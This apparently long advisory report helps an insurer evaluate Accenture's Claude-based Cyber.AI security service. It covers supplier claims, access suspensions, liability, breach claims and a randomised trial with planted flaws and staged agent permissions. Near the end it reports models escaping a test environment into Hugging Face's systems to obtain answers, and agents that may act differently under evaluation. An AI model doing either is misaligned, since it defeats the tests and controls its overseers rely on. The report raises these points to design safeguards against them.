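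The services firms are Accenture, BCG, Deloitte, Infosys and PwC. Their staff can connect tools from different makers, find the department responsible for a forgotten API and persuade it to fix the problem. This helps most when the obstacle is the organisation rather than the technology. Hiring a services firm is probably the most expensive option, and the client may still need the firm after the project ends. Cyber.AI belongs mainly in this group, although it includes a platform as well as consultants.

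The insurer could also combine routes, for example by scanning its code with Claude Security and hiring Accenture only for the identity migration. It would then want to avoid paying two suppliers to find the same flaws.

### What the suppliers report

In May 2026, Anthropic published a round-up of its security partners' work with Claude Opus. It covers Cyber.AI and six competing offerings:

| Offering | Task | Reported result | Where measured |
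|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz Red Agent | Attacks running web applications and APIs to find flaws | Tests over 150,000 assets a week and finds thousands of serious flaws, with no false positives | Customers' live systems |
| Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Frontier AI Defense | Experts use Claude to find flaws and work out how an attacker could combine them | A year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks | Internal tests |
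| CrowdStrike Frontier AI Readiness and Resilience Service | Hunts for unknown flaws in customers' applications and speeds up repairs | None | – |
| TrendAI Vision One | Finds flaws and blocks attacks on them until the software's maker issues a patch | Protection up to 96 days before the patch | Not stated |
| Deloitte Continuous Threat Exposure Management | Finds, ranks and repairs flaws, and designs other protections when no patch exists | Repairs in hours instead of days or weeks, without figures | Not stated |
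| PwC Claude Native Cybersecurity | Helps companies put AI into use safely and adds Claude to their security work | AI in use within weeks instead of quarters, without figures | Not stated |
| Accenture Cyber.AI | Links security data and runs missions | Wider testing coverage and faster scans | Accenture's own systems |

These figures can't be ranked because they measure different things. Wiz reports the number of assets it tests, Palo Alto Networks the human effort it saves, TrendAI the days of early protection, and Accenture its coverage and waiting time. Wiz's 150,000 assets are about 94 times Accenture's 1,600 applications but less than a third of Accenture's 500,000 APIs, so which company looks ahead depends on the comparison. Wiz's total also appears to cover many customers, while Accenture's figures cover one company.

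The Palo Alto Networks result works out to at least 17 times the usual speed (52 weeks ÷ 3). However, the round-up doesn't say whether the year's work was for one tester or a large team, or whether the AI found the same flaws that people would have.

Wiz's result is the most impressive because it comes from customers' live systems and includes a measure of precision, though not of recall.

CrowdStrike, Deloitte and PwC may do as well as the others, since several offerings had only recently become available. The suppliers measured their own work, and Anthropic earns money whichever one a customer picks.

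Anthropic also wrote that all the offerings ran on the same Opus capability. Claude therefore gives Accenture no obvious advantage over these rivals, and any advantage has to come from its agents, data or staff. Accenture is also not unusual in how widely its employees use Claude. eWeek's *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Massive AI Partnership* notes that Deloitte has been rolling Claude out to more than 470,000 employees, compared with the 30,000 Accenture staff who were due for training.

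### Relying on Claude

A security team needs its tools to work during an attack, but on 12 June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost access to two models without warning. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government ordered the company to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Customers who used them through Amazon's cloud lost access too, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

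The government was worried about a way to bypass the models' safeguards, though Anthropic disputed how serious it was. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that some American operators of critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5 on 27 June, and that Anthropic planned to begin restoring general access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. New filters then temporarily sent some routine coding work to the older Opus 4.8.

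Cyber.AI probably kept running, because the order didn't affect Anthropic's other models and Anthropic had said three weeks earlier that Cyber.AI used Opus. An order covering Opus would have been much worse for Accenture's clients. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls could be awkward for a consulting firm whose staff for a single project may live in several countries.

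The change in November was milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that AI companies should slow down enough to build the technology safely. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models". The company had found that its misuse classifiers, which filter harmful requests, were not good enough for more capable models. The pause lasts until the classifiers improve, and Anthropic has given no date.

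Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. The delay is at least six weeks, and Anthropic may extend it. The six-week figure does not apply to the pause on releases.

Little changes immediately for business customers. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 all remain available and that nothing in the essay suggested Anthropic would withdraw or alter them. But customers can't plan around the next model. The insurer shouldn't pay extra if a supplier promises that a better Claude will improve its results by spring.

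The classifiers also matter to security customers because such filters can block legitimate tests. Better classifiers might distinguish the insurer's testers from criminals more reliably, but they might also be stricter. Anthropic hasn't said which effect customers should expect.

A platform that can switch to another company's model offers some protection against shutdowns and delays. But switching has risks, because two models can give very different results on the same task, as they did in the Airbnb engineers' tests. A client would want notice of any change, a repeat of the tests it relied on when it bought the product, and the right to refuse a model. The insurer, for example, might need to refuse if it isn't allowed to send medical data to a second AI company.

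Neither Accenture nor Anthropic has said whether Cyber.AI has a backup model. Either way, the insurer should keep a few fixed playbooks that work without AI, at least for suspending accounts and isolating servers.

Anthropic's business terms allow it to update its prices, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. A Cyber.AI client presumably pays Accenture, so the effect depends on whether Accenture can pass an increase on. If Claude accounts for 20% of the insurer's bill and Anthropic raises its prices by 25%, passing on the full increase would add 5% to the bill. Heavier use could add much more, since an agent that investigates every alert uses the model far more than one that investigates a few.

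### Where the data goes

A mission could send the insurer's data to Accenture, Anthropic and a cloud provider. According to ConductAtlas's May 2026 summary, Anthropic's business terms let customers keep their rights to what they send and own what the model produces, and prohibit Anthropic from training its models on either.

Anthropic may still store the data, even for customers with a "zero data retention" arrangement, under which it normally doesn't keep their requests. Anthropic's *API and data retention* makes an exception for several Fable and Mythos models, whose data Anthropic must store for 30 days unless it expressly agrees otherwise. Anthropic then deletes the data automatically, unless the law requires keeping it or Anthropic's safety systems have flagged it. Security work seems more likely than most work to be flagged.

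Eligible organisations can add encryption keys that they control and logs of access to their data. Anthropic says that when a customer uses Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment. Cyber.AI may connect to Claude differently, so the insurer would need Accenture to tell it where each copy of its data is stored and when it is deleted.

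The insurer can also send less data. An agent investigating a double payment needs the claim reference, the amount and the time, but not the customer's diagnosis.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Suppose an agent wrongly suspends the insurer's payment account, and 30,000 customers get their money two days late. The cause might be an outdated record from the insurer, a badly designed Accenture agent, a misreading by Claude, or an analyst who approved the suspension without checking it. It could easily be two of these at once. Without a clear contract, the companies could spend months arguing about the cause.

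Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are an agreement between Anthropic and the organisation that uses its services. If Accenture holds the Claude account behind Cyber.AI, Accenture is probably Anthropic's customer, and the insurer's main claim would be against Accenture.

A company that uses Claude directly has limited protection. According to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap*, neither side is responsible for indirect losses such as lost profits, and total liability can't exceed what the customer paid Anthropic in the previous 12 months. If the insurer paid $200,000 in that time and a mistake cost it $5 million, it could recover at most 4% of its loss. ConductAtlas lists a liability cap for 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks.

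Other terms give the customer more responsibility. An archived version requires customers to judge whether the model's output suits their purpose and when a person should review it. Customers may also have to cover certain claims that outsiders bring against Anthropic. ConductAtlas (2026) quotes a clause that applies to claims including those about data the customer supplied and use that breaks Anthropic's rules. If the insurer's agent attacked a hospital's server without permission and the hospital sued Anthropic, the insurer might have to pay.

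Amodei has argued that AI companies should be legally responsible when they fail to take reasonable care. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes his view that responsibility "should be apportioned based on fault". This position concerns legislation and doesn't remove the cap from Anthropic's contracts.

Accenture hasn't published liability terms for Cyber.AI, but it has shown some willingness to take on risk in a managed security service it launched with the software company ServiceNow in June 2026. Rex Thexton, the technology chief of Accenture's cybersecurity business, said of that service, "We're helping assume some of that risk and guaranteeing outcomes" (Kovar, 2026, *Accenture, ServiceNow Take On Legacy Applications, Security With Agentic AI Push*). A Cyber.AI buyer could ask for a similar guarantee that specifies the outcome and the compensation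 in writing.

### What Accenture stands to gain

The ServiceNow offering partly overlaps with Cyber.AI. It helps clients replace old security tools, track risks from their suppliers and comply with regulations. Accenture charges for it by results instead of hours. Accenture also sells detection and response built on Microsoft's products, and it counts Google and OpenAI among its main AI partners. Its investment in XBOW gives it another reason to prefer XBOW's testing software to Wiz's.

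Accenture is about to own more of the products it might recommend. In June 2026 it announced security acquisitions worth $4.18 billion, according to the Greek financial news site Sofokleous10, citing Reuters. It planned to buy a majority of Dragos and all of runZero and NetRise. RunZero's products help companies manage their digital assets, and NetRise specialises in device security. Accenture expected to complete the deals in August or September, subject to approval.

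The three companies have combined annual recurring revenue of $208 million, so Accenture agreed to pay about 20 times that. It will want to sell their products to many more clients. An Accenture consultant assessing the insurer's security might conclude that the insurer needs a better list of its devices, and that runZero is the best way to get one. This could be good advice, especially if runZero works well with Cyber.AI. But the insurer should ask which recommended products Accenture owns, has invested in or earns money from, and get a price for at least one alternative. It could also hire a different firm for the initial assessment.

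Accenture doesn't appear to have disclosed any revenue or client numbers for Cyber.AI, and the acquisitions don't show how well it is selling. At the launch, Accenture mentioned only one outside user, the unnamed agriculture company. Thexton was more open about the ServiceNow service, which he said had "a couple of clients" within days of its announcement.

Broader figures can't replace the missing data on Cyber.AI. According to Sofokleous10, Accenture already had a cybersecurity business of about $10 billion, so even $100 million from Cyber.AI would be about 1% of it. Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026) reports that Accenture expected its work with newer AI and data partners, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir, to more than double. That forecast came six days before the Cyber.AI launch and covers many kinds of work besides security.

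The number of clients using Cyber.AI matters to a buyer. One of the first ten clients might get a lower price and plenty of attention from Accenture's best engineers, but would also run into more of the early faults. A company is also more likely to drop a product that few clients use.

### Accenture as Anthropic's evaluator

In September 2026, Accenture's Faculty business became an embedded evaluator of Anthropic's models, with staff testing them from inside Anthropic. Anthropic pays for this work, and Accenture also makes money by selling services based on Claude.

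On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter about embedded evaluators in general. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their view that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with the leading AI companies. Accenture appears to fail that test, and an Accenture evaluator who finds a serious problem in Claude could hurt sales of Accenture's own products.

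Anthropic said it was funding the work directly because the work was urgent, but that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. It also said that independent evaluators don't reduce its responsibility for its models. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal isn't exclusive. Anthropic has since brought in other evaluators, including METR, a non-profit that says it takes no money from AI companies.

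Having more evaluators should make it harder for one company's interests to distort the results, but it doesn't remove Accenture's conflict of interest. A Cyber.AI buyer would therefore benefit from evidence about Claude's safety from someone other than Accenture. Faculty's evaluation covers Anthropic's models and safeguards, so even an impartial report wouldn't show whether Cyber.AI works.

### The July data theft claim

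A supplier that connects to a client's security tools may hold logins to the client's systems and a list of their unfixed flaws, so the supplier's own security matters a great deal. Attackers have claimed twice in the past five months to have stolen data from Accenture.

In July 2026, someone using the name "888" offered Accenture data for sale on a criminal forum. Help Net Security's *Accenture acknowledges security incident following 35GB data theft claim* reports that the seller claimed to have just over 35GB of source code. The seller said the data included configuration files and several kinds of keys and access tokens, some for Microsoft's Azure cloud. As evidence, the seller posted a screenshot that seemed to show someone copying a private code repository at an Accenture web address.

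Accenture confirmed much less, telling Help Net Security that it was aware of an "isolated matter", had "remediated its source", and had seen no effect on its operations or services. It didn't confirm that anyone had taken data. The headline of IT Masters Mag's *Accenture confirma filtración de datos y código fuente en 2026* (2026) says that Accenture confirmed a leak of data and source code, but the article says the company didn't comment on the type or amount of data. Accenture also didn't explain how the intruder got in or say whether the incident affected clients' data.

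The seller's claim is weak evidence. In 2024, "888" advertised data on 32,826 current and former Accenture employees, but Accenture said the files contained only three names and email addresses. The screenshot is better evidence that someone reached at least one repository, and Accenture's statement that it fixed the source suggests there was a problem. If the data includes even one working key, that could matter more than gigabytes of old code.

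### The December ransomware claim

INC Ransom, a gang probably linked to Russia, listed Accenture as a victim at the start of December. Ransomware gangs typically lock a company's files, steal copies or do both, then demand payment. Cybernews' *Accenture faces new ransomware claims over alleged 35GB data leak* reports that INC claimed to have more than 35GB of files, some belonging to companies that had hired Accenture as a contractor. The gang also claimed to have login details for an Accenture storage area on Amazon's cloud.

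The gang posted 23 images as proof and set a deadline of around 23 December, according to Infobae's *Un grupo de ciberdelincuentes dice haber robado 35 GB de datos* (2026). The first image appears to be the cover of a security assessment for a US government health programme's system. If the image is genuine, the stolen files may include descriptions of a client's security weaknesses.

Accenture first said that the matter was "limited to a single environment" and that it had no evidence of widespread impact on its own or clients' systems. By 3 December, it had said that the incident involved a service delivery environment for one client, not Accenture's own systems, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Accenture Responds to INC Ransomware Group’s Data Theft Claims*. Accenture hasn't confirmed how much data the gang took or what the data contained, and Gupta notes in *Accenture probes security breach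 after ransomware group claims major data theft* that nobody has independently verified either.

Accenture's wording does not rule out serious harm. An incident can leave almost all of a company's clients unaffected and still be disastrous for one of them. Accenture presumably does client work in a service delivery environment, so the distinction between that environment and Accenture's own systems may not reassure an affected client.

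Both claims involve about 35GB, so INC may be reselling the July data. Infobae notes that extortion groups sometimes exaggerate or republish old material. But the attackers describe rather different files, and Dominic Alvieri, a security analyst quoted by Cybernews, believes the incidents are unrelated. Nobody has confirmed a link so far.

### Questions for Accenture

Accenture is a large and attractive target, with about 9,000 clients, so some incidents are to be expected. Other incidents include four unprotected cloud storage areas that a researcher found in 2017 and an attack by the LockBit ransomware gang in 2021. WIRED's allegation about a contractor's agent on a Pentagon system, which Accenture denies, also concerns how well the company controls access to clients' systems.

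Neither the July nor the December claim shows that Cyber.AI failed. Nothing public indicates that the affected systems were among the 1,600 applications Accenture covers with it, or that attackers reached any Cyber.AI data. The insurer could reasonably ask Accenture:

- Did Cyber.AI cover the repository in July or the client environment in December, and if so, did it raise an alert before the attackers made their claims?
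- Has Accenture replaced every key and password that the intruders could have reached?
- Where would Accenture keep the insurer's linked security records, and could a break-in at another client expose them?
- Which of the insurer's systems would Accenture's staff and agents be able to log in to, and how quickly could the insurer cut off that access itself?
- How many hours after discovering a possible breach would Accenture have to tell the insurer?

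Accenture may refuse to discuss another client's incident, especially during an investigation. It should still be able to answer the questions about the insurer's own data and put the notification deadline in the contract. It could also show the insurer an outside auditor's report on the environment that would hold the data, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

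## Running a trial before wider use

Customers need a trial to learn how well Cyber.AI would work on their own systems. Accenture says they can begin with a readiness assessment, but that is unlikely to show this. Accenture's before-and-after figures don't show it either, because they come from Accenture's own applications and have no comparison group.

In *SATE VI Report*, Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023) advise buyers of code scanners to test a tool on their own code before relying on it. Their advice is based on an exercise they ran for NIST, in which 15 scanners searched several programs for known flaws. One scanner did best on two programs but less well on a third.

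### One task and a written plan

The insurer should start with one task, because finding flaws, moving accounts and sorting alerts need different measures. If it chooses to find and fix flaws in its 200 web applications, it first records three months of current performance, including flaws found, repair times and staff hours. This record will also show whether the existing process performs normally during the trial, since people may work harder when they know someone is comparing them with a machine.

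The insurer then writes down what counts as success and what harm it won't accept. Success might mean finding at least 10 percentage points more of the flaws that testers plant, at no higher cost per repair. Unacceptable harm might be an unauthorised change to a live system, or an outage that leaves customers unable to file claims for more than ten minutes. If the insurer waits for the results before deciding, Cyber.AI's supporters could pick whichever measure improved.

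A short practice run can expose bad rules. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA for systems that find and patch flaws on their own. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw itself before its patch could score, which held back systems good at patching but weak at finding flaws. The organisers changed that rule for the final and ran three unscored rounds first.

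### Assigning applications at random

If managers choose which applications Cyber.AI gets, they may pick the newest ones, with tidy code and good documentation. Cyber.AI would then look better than it is. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups will differ much at the start. The insurer can make them more alike by pairing similar applications, such as two old payment systems, and tossing a coin to decide which one in each pair Cyber.AI gets. Applications that share code should go in the same group, because repairing the shared code fixes all of them.

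Other tools and staffing must stay the same. If the insurer buys another scanner or hires two programmers halfway through, it won't know which change produced any improvement. In DARPA's final, each team had the same budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for AI models.

If one team of programmers repairs flaws for both groups, a long list from Cyber.AI could delay the other group's repairs and make the existing process look slower than it is. The insurer can prevent this by reserving equal programmer hours for each group.

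If four Accenture consultants help during the trial, the insurer is measuring Cyber.AI and the consultants together. It may intend to buy both, but the price should then include the consultants, and the result may not hold after they leave.

### Starting with read-only access

At first, Cyber.AI reads records and code and makes recommendations, while the insurer's staff make every change. The permissions on Cyber.AI's account should enforce this, because an instruction not to change anything works only if the agent follows it.

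Tests that attack running software should use copies with invented customer records and no connection to real payments. To protect live data, Microsoft runs such tests on non-production copies that run the same code as its live services.

Cyber.AI and the existing tools then work on their own groups for the same period. The staff who check whether a reported flaw is real shouldn't know which process reported it. The insurer compares seven measures:

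| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Recall | Planted flaws found ÷ all planted flaws |
| Precision | Real flaws reported ÷ all reports |
| Time to a verified fix | Time from starting the scan to having a working repair in use |
| Repeat failures | Share of repaired flaws that return or remain open to a similar attack within 90 days |
| Staff hours | All time spent on setup, false reports, repairs and reviews |
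| Outages | Number and length of interruptions caused by tests or repairs |
| Total cost | Software, consultants, AI use, staff and outages |

An average repair time leaves out unfixed flaws, so a process that fixes only easy flaws can look fast. The insurer should also report the share of real flaws fixed within 30 days.

### What counts as a verified fix

As the P2Patch experiment showed, rerunning the original attack isn't enough to verify a repair. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI agents 213 flaws to repair in C and C++ software. The most successful agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked the original attack in 97.2% of cases, but only 59.2% of its repairs also blocked variations on the attack and kept the software working.

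They describe one such repair to mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. One part of mruby packed data incorrectly, and another part crashed when it read the data. The agent added a check where the crash occurred but did not fix the packing error. The reported crash stopped, but similar commands could still cause crashes, and some harmless programs could silently produce wrong answers.

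These results probably understate how well agents would do on an ordinary mixture of flaws, because the researchers chose flaws whose cause was some distance from the crash. Web applications also tend to have different kinds of flaws, but the insurer can use the same checks. For the double-payment flaw, a verified fix would refuse repeated requests whether they arrive together or minutes apart, still pay second instalments, and pass the application's existing tests. Someone who didn't write the fix should choose the tests, and both groups should face the same standard.

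### A worked example with planted flaws

The insurer's figures in this example are invented. The insurer splits its 200 applications evenly into two groups. In the Cyber.AI group, testers plant one flaw in the test copy of each application, for a total of 100. Cyber.AI finds 80 of them, so its recall is 80%.

Another set of 100 flaws would probably give a slightly different result. A formula called the Wilson interval estimates how much uncertainty this creates. If *p* is the recall, *n* is the number of flaws and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends of the range are:

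(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The range for recall here is (0.819 ± 0.081) ÷ 1.038, or about 71% to 87%. If the insurer repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the ranges it calculated would contain the true recall.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend the Wilson interval for small tests of AI models. In their simulations with 100 questions, the more common formula's 95% ranges contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The common formula also leaves no margin of error after a perfect score. If Cyber.AI found all 100 flaws, that formula would give a range of 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would give 96% to 100%.

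Both formulas assume that finding one flaw doesn't affect the chance of finding another. If the testers had put five flaws in each of 20 applications, one failed login could hide all five flaws in an application, and the true uncertainty would be greater than the formulas give. Planting one flaw per application largely avoids this problem.

A recall of 80% doesn't show that Cyber.AI is an improvement, because the existing process might also find 80 if the flaws are easy. The testers therefore need to plant the same 100 types of flaw, at the same difficulty, in the other group. Two possible results show why this matters:

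| Flaws the existing process finds | Cyber.AI's lead | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 78 of 100 | 2 percentage points | 9 points behind to 13 ahead |
| 55 of 100 | 25 percentage points | 12 to 37 points ahead |

In the first case, the insurer has no good evidence that Cyber.AI finds more flaws. In the second, Cyber.AI's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Even then, Cyber.AI might find far fewer than 80% of the insurer's real flaws. Delaitre and colleagues planted flaws in Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic. Excluding scanners that found none, the scanners found an average of 29% of the planted flaws and only 9% of the flaws that were already there. Many of the planted flaws were simpler. Realistic flaws are still hard to produce, but Delaitre and colleagues recommend ones that fit into the existing code, appear only with unusual inputs, and come with proof that someone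 can trigger them.

The insurer could also restore flaws that its own programmers have fixed. These are more realistic, and a model is less likely to have seen their fixes than those for famous public flaws. Shen and colleagues found that about 25% of AI agents' patches for an older, public set of flaws closely matched the original programmers' patches, which suggests that the models had memorized some of them.

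The testers should keep the list of planted flaws where no agent can reach it. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate described an OpenAI test in which models left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to obtain the answers. OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for that test, so similar behaviour from Cyber.AI is less likely, but protecting the list is easy enough to be worth doing anyway.

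### The cost of each verified fix

To calculate the cost of a verified fix, the insurer divides each group's total cost by the number of real flaws it has fixed and verified. Repairs to planted flaws don't count, because the testers created those flaws. Continuing the invented example:

| | Cyber.AI | Existing process |
|---|---|---|
| Software, consultants and AI use | $290,000 | $95,000 |
| 2,000 staff hours at $100 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
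| Outages | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Total cost | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Verified fixes | 250 | 120 |
| Cost per verified fix | $2,000 | $2,500 |

Cyber.AI costs $200,000 more and produces 130 more fixes, so each extra fix costs about $1,540. If Cyber.AI had marked 400 flaws as fixed and the insurer had accepted that number without checking, the cost per fix would have seemed to be only $1,250.

The insurer should also compare the severity of the flaws. If most of the 250 fixes are minor and most of the 120 are critical, the existing process may be better value.

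### Allowing actions that can be undone

If the read-only results are good enough, the insurer can widen Cyber.AI's permissions in this order:

1. Add notes to repair tickets.
2. Apply repairs to test copies.
3. Release repairs to low-risk live applications, such as the canteen menu, after an engineer approves each one.
4. Release certain types of repair to those applications without individual approval.

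The trial excludes payments, customer records and deletions. Before Cyber.AI gets each new permission, staff practise reversing the action it allows. Restoring the previous version of the canteen menu program after a repair might take two minutes, but that won't restore the data if the repair also changed the database.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this gradual approach in their May guidance, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's access. They don't say how many successful actions are enough. An agent that completes 200 actions in a row without an error could still have a true error rate of nearly 2%, or almost 20 errors a week at 1,000 actions a week. That might be acceptable for adding notes to tickets but not for releasing fixes.

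The agencies acknowledge that methods for evaluating agents are still developing. Small changes in wording can alter the results, tests only partly reproduce real conditions, and agents may behave differently during an evaluation. The insurer can vary the wording of its tasks and mix tests with ordinary work. It should also keep measuring after the trial, because a good result applies only to the version and permissions that were tested.

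### Simple checks for Agent Shield

The insurer can check whether Agent Shield's basic functions work by using test agents that have access only to dummy files:

| Function | Test | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Listing agents | Start ten test agents, including some from other suppliers if the contract covers them | All ten appear, with the correct owners |
| Blocking an action | Ask an agent to rename a dummy file that the policy says it must not change | The file keeps its name |
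| Recording it | Compare Agent Shield's log with the tester's notes | The log shows the correct agent, action, rule and time |
| Stopping an agent | Have an agent add a line to a dummy file every second, then order it to stop | No new lines appear after the agreed limit |

For the blocking test, the agent's account needs ordinary permission to rename the file. Otherwise the file system might refuse the request, and testers would mistakenly attribute the block to Agent Shield.

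The time limit should depend on what a real agent could do before it stops. An agent that can copy 50 customer files a second could copy 250 in five seconds, so a five-second limit may be too long for that agent.

The insurer should repeat the tests at busy times and include plenty of permitted actions to see how many Agent Shield wrongly blocks. Passing would show only that the basic controls work in ordinary conditions, so specialists should separately test whether they would withstand a skilled attacker. If Accenture can't demonstrate these functions, the insurer should keep Cyber.AI's agents read-only unless its own controls can do the same job.

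### When to stop

The insurer should end the trial if:

- customer data reaches a system or company outside the agreement
- an agent makes an unauthorised change to a live system and nobody can explain why
- staff can't stop an agent or cut off its access
- an agent causes more harm than the written plan allows.

It should return Cyber.AI to read-only access if:

- a repair causes a smaller outage
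- staff can't reverse an action within the agreed time
- an agent or one of its actions is missing from the records
- repeat failures rise above the limit in the plan
- Accenture changes the AI model or makes another major update.

After the model changes, the insurer should repeat the tests with new planted flaws and keep the results separate from the earlier ones, because combining them could hide a decline.

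The analyst on call should be able to remove an agent's permissions without waiting for a manager or Accenture. The agencies' May guidance also recommends automatic restrictions when an agent behaves unexpectedly. Restoring access should require a written explanation of the problem and a successful repeat of the failed test.

The insurer should set the trial's end date in advance and not stop early because of good results. If it checks every week and ends the trial the first time Cyber.AI is clearly ahead, that lead may just be chance. If Cyber.AI hasn't met the target by the end date, the insurer should keep its existing process.
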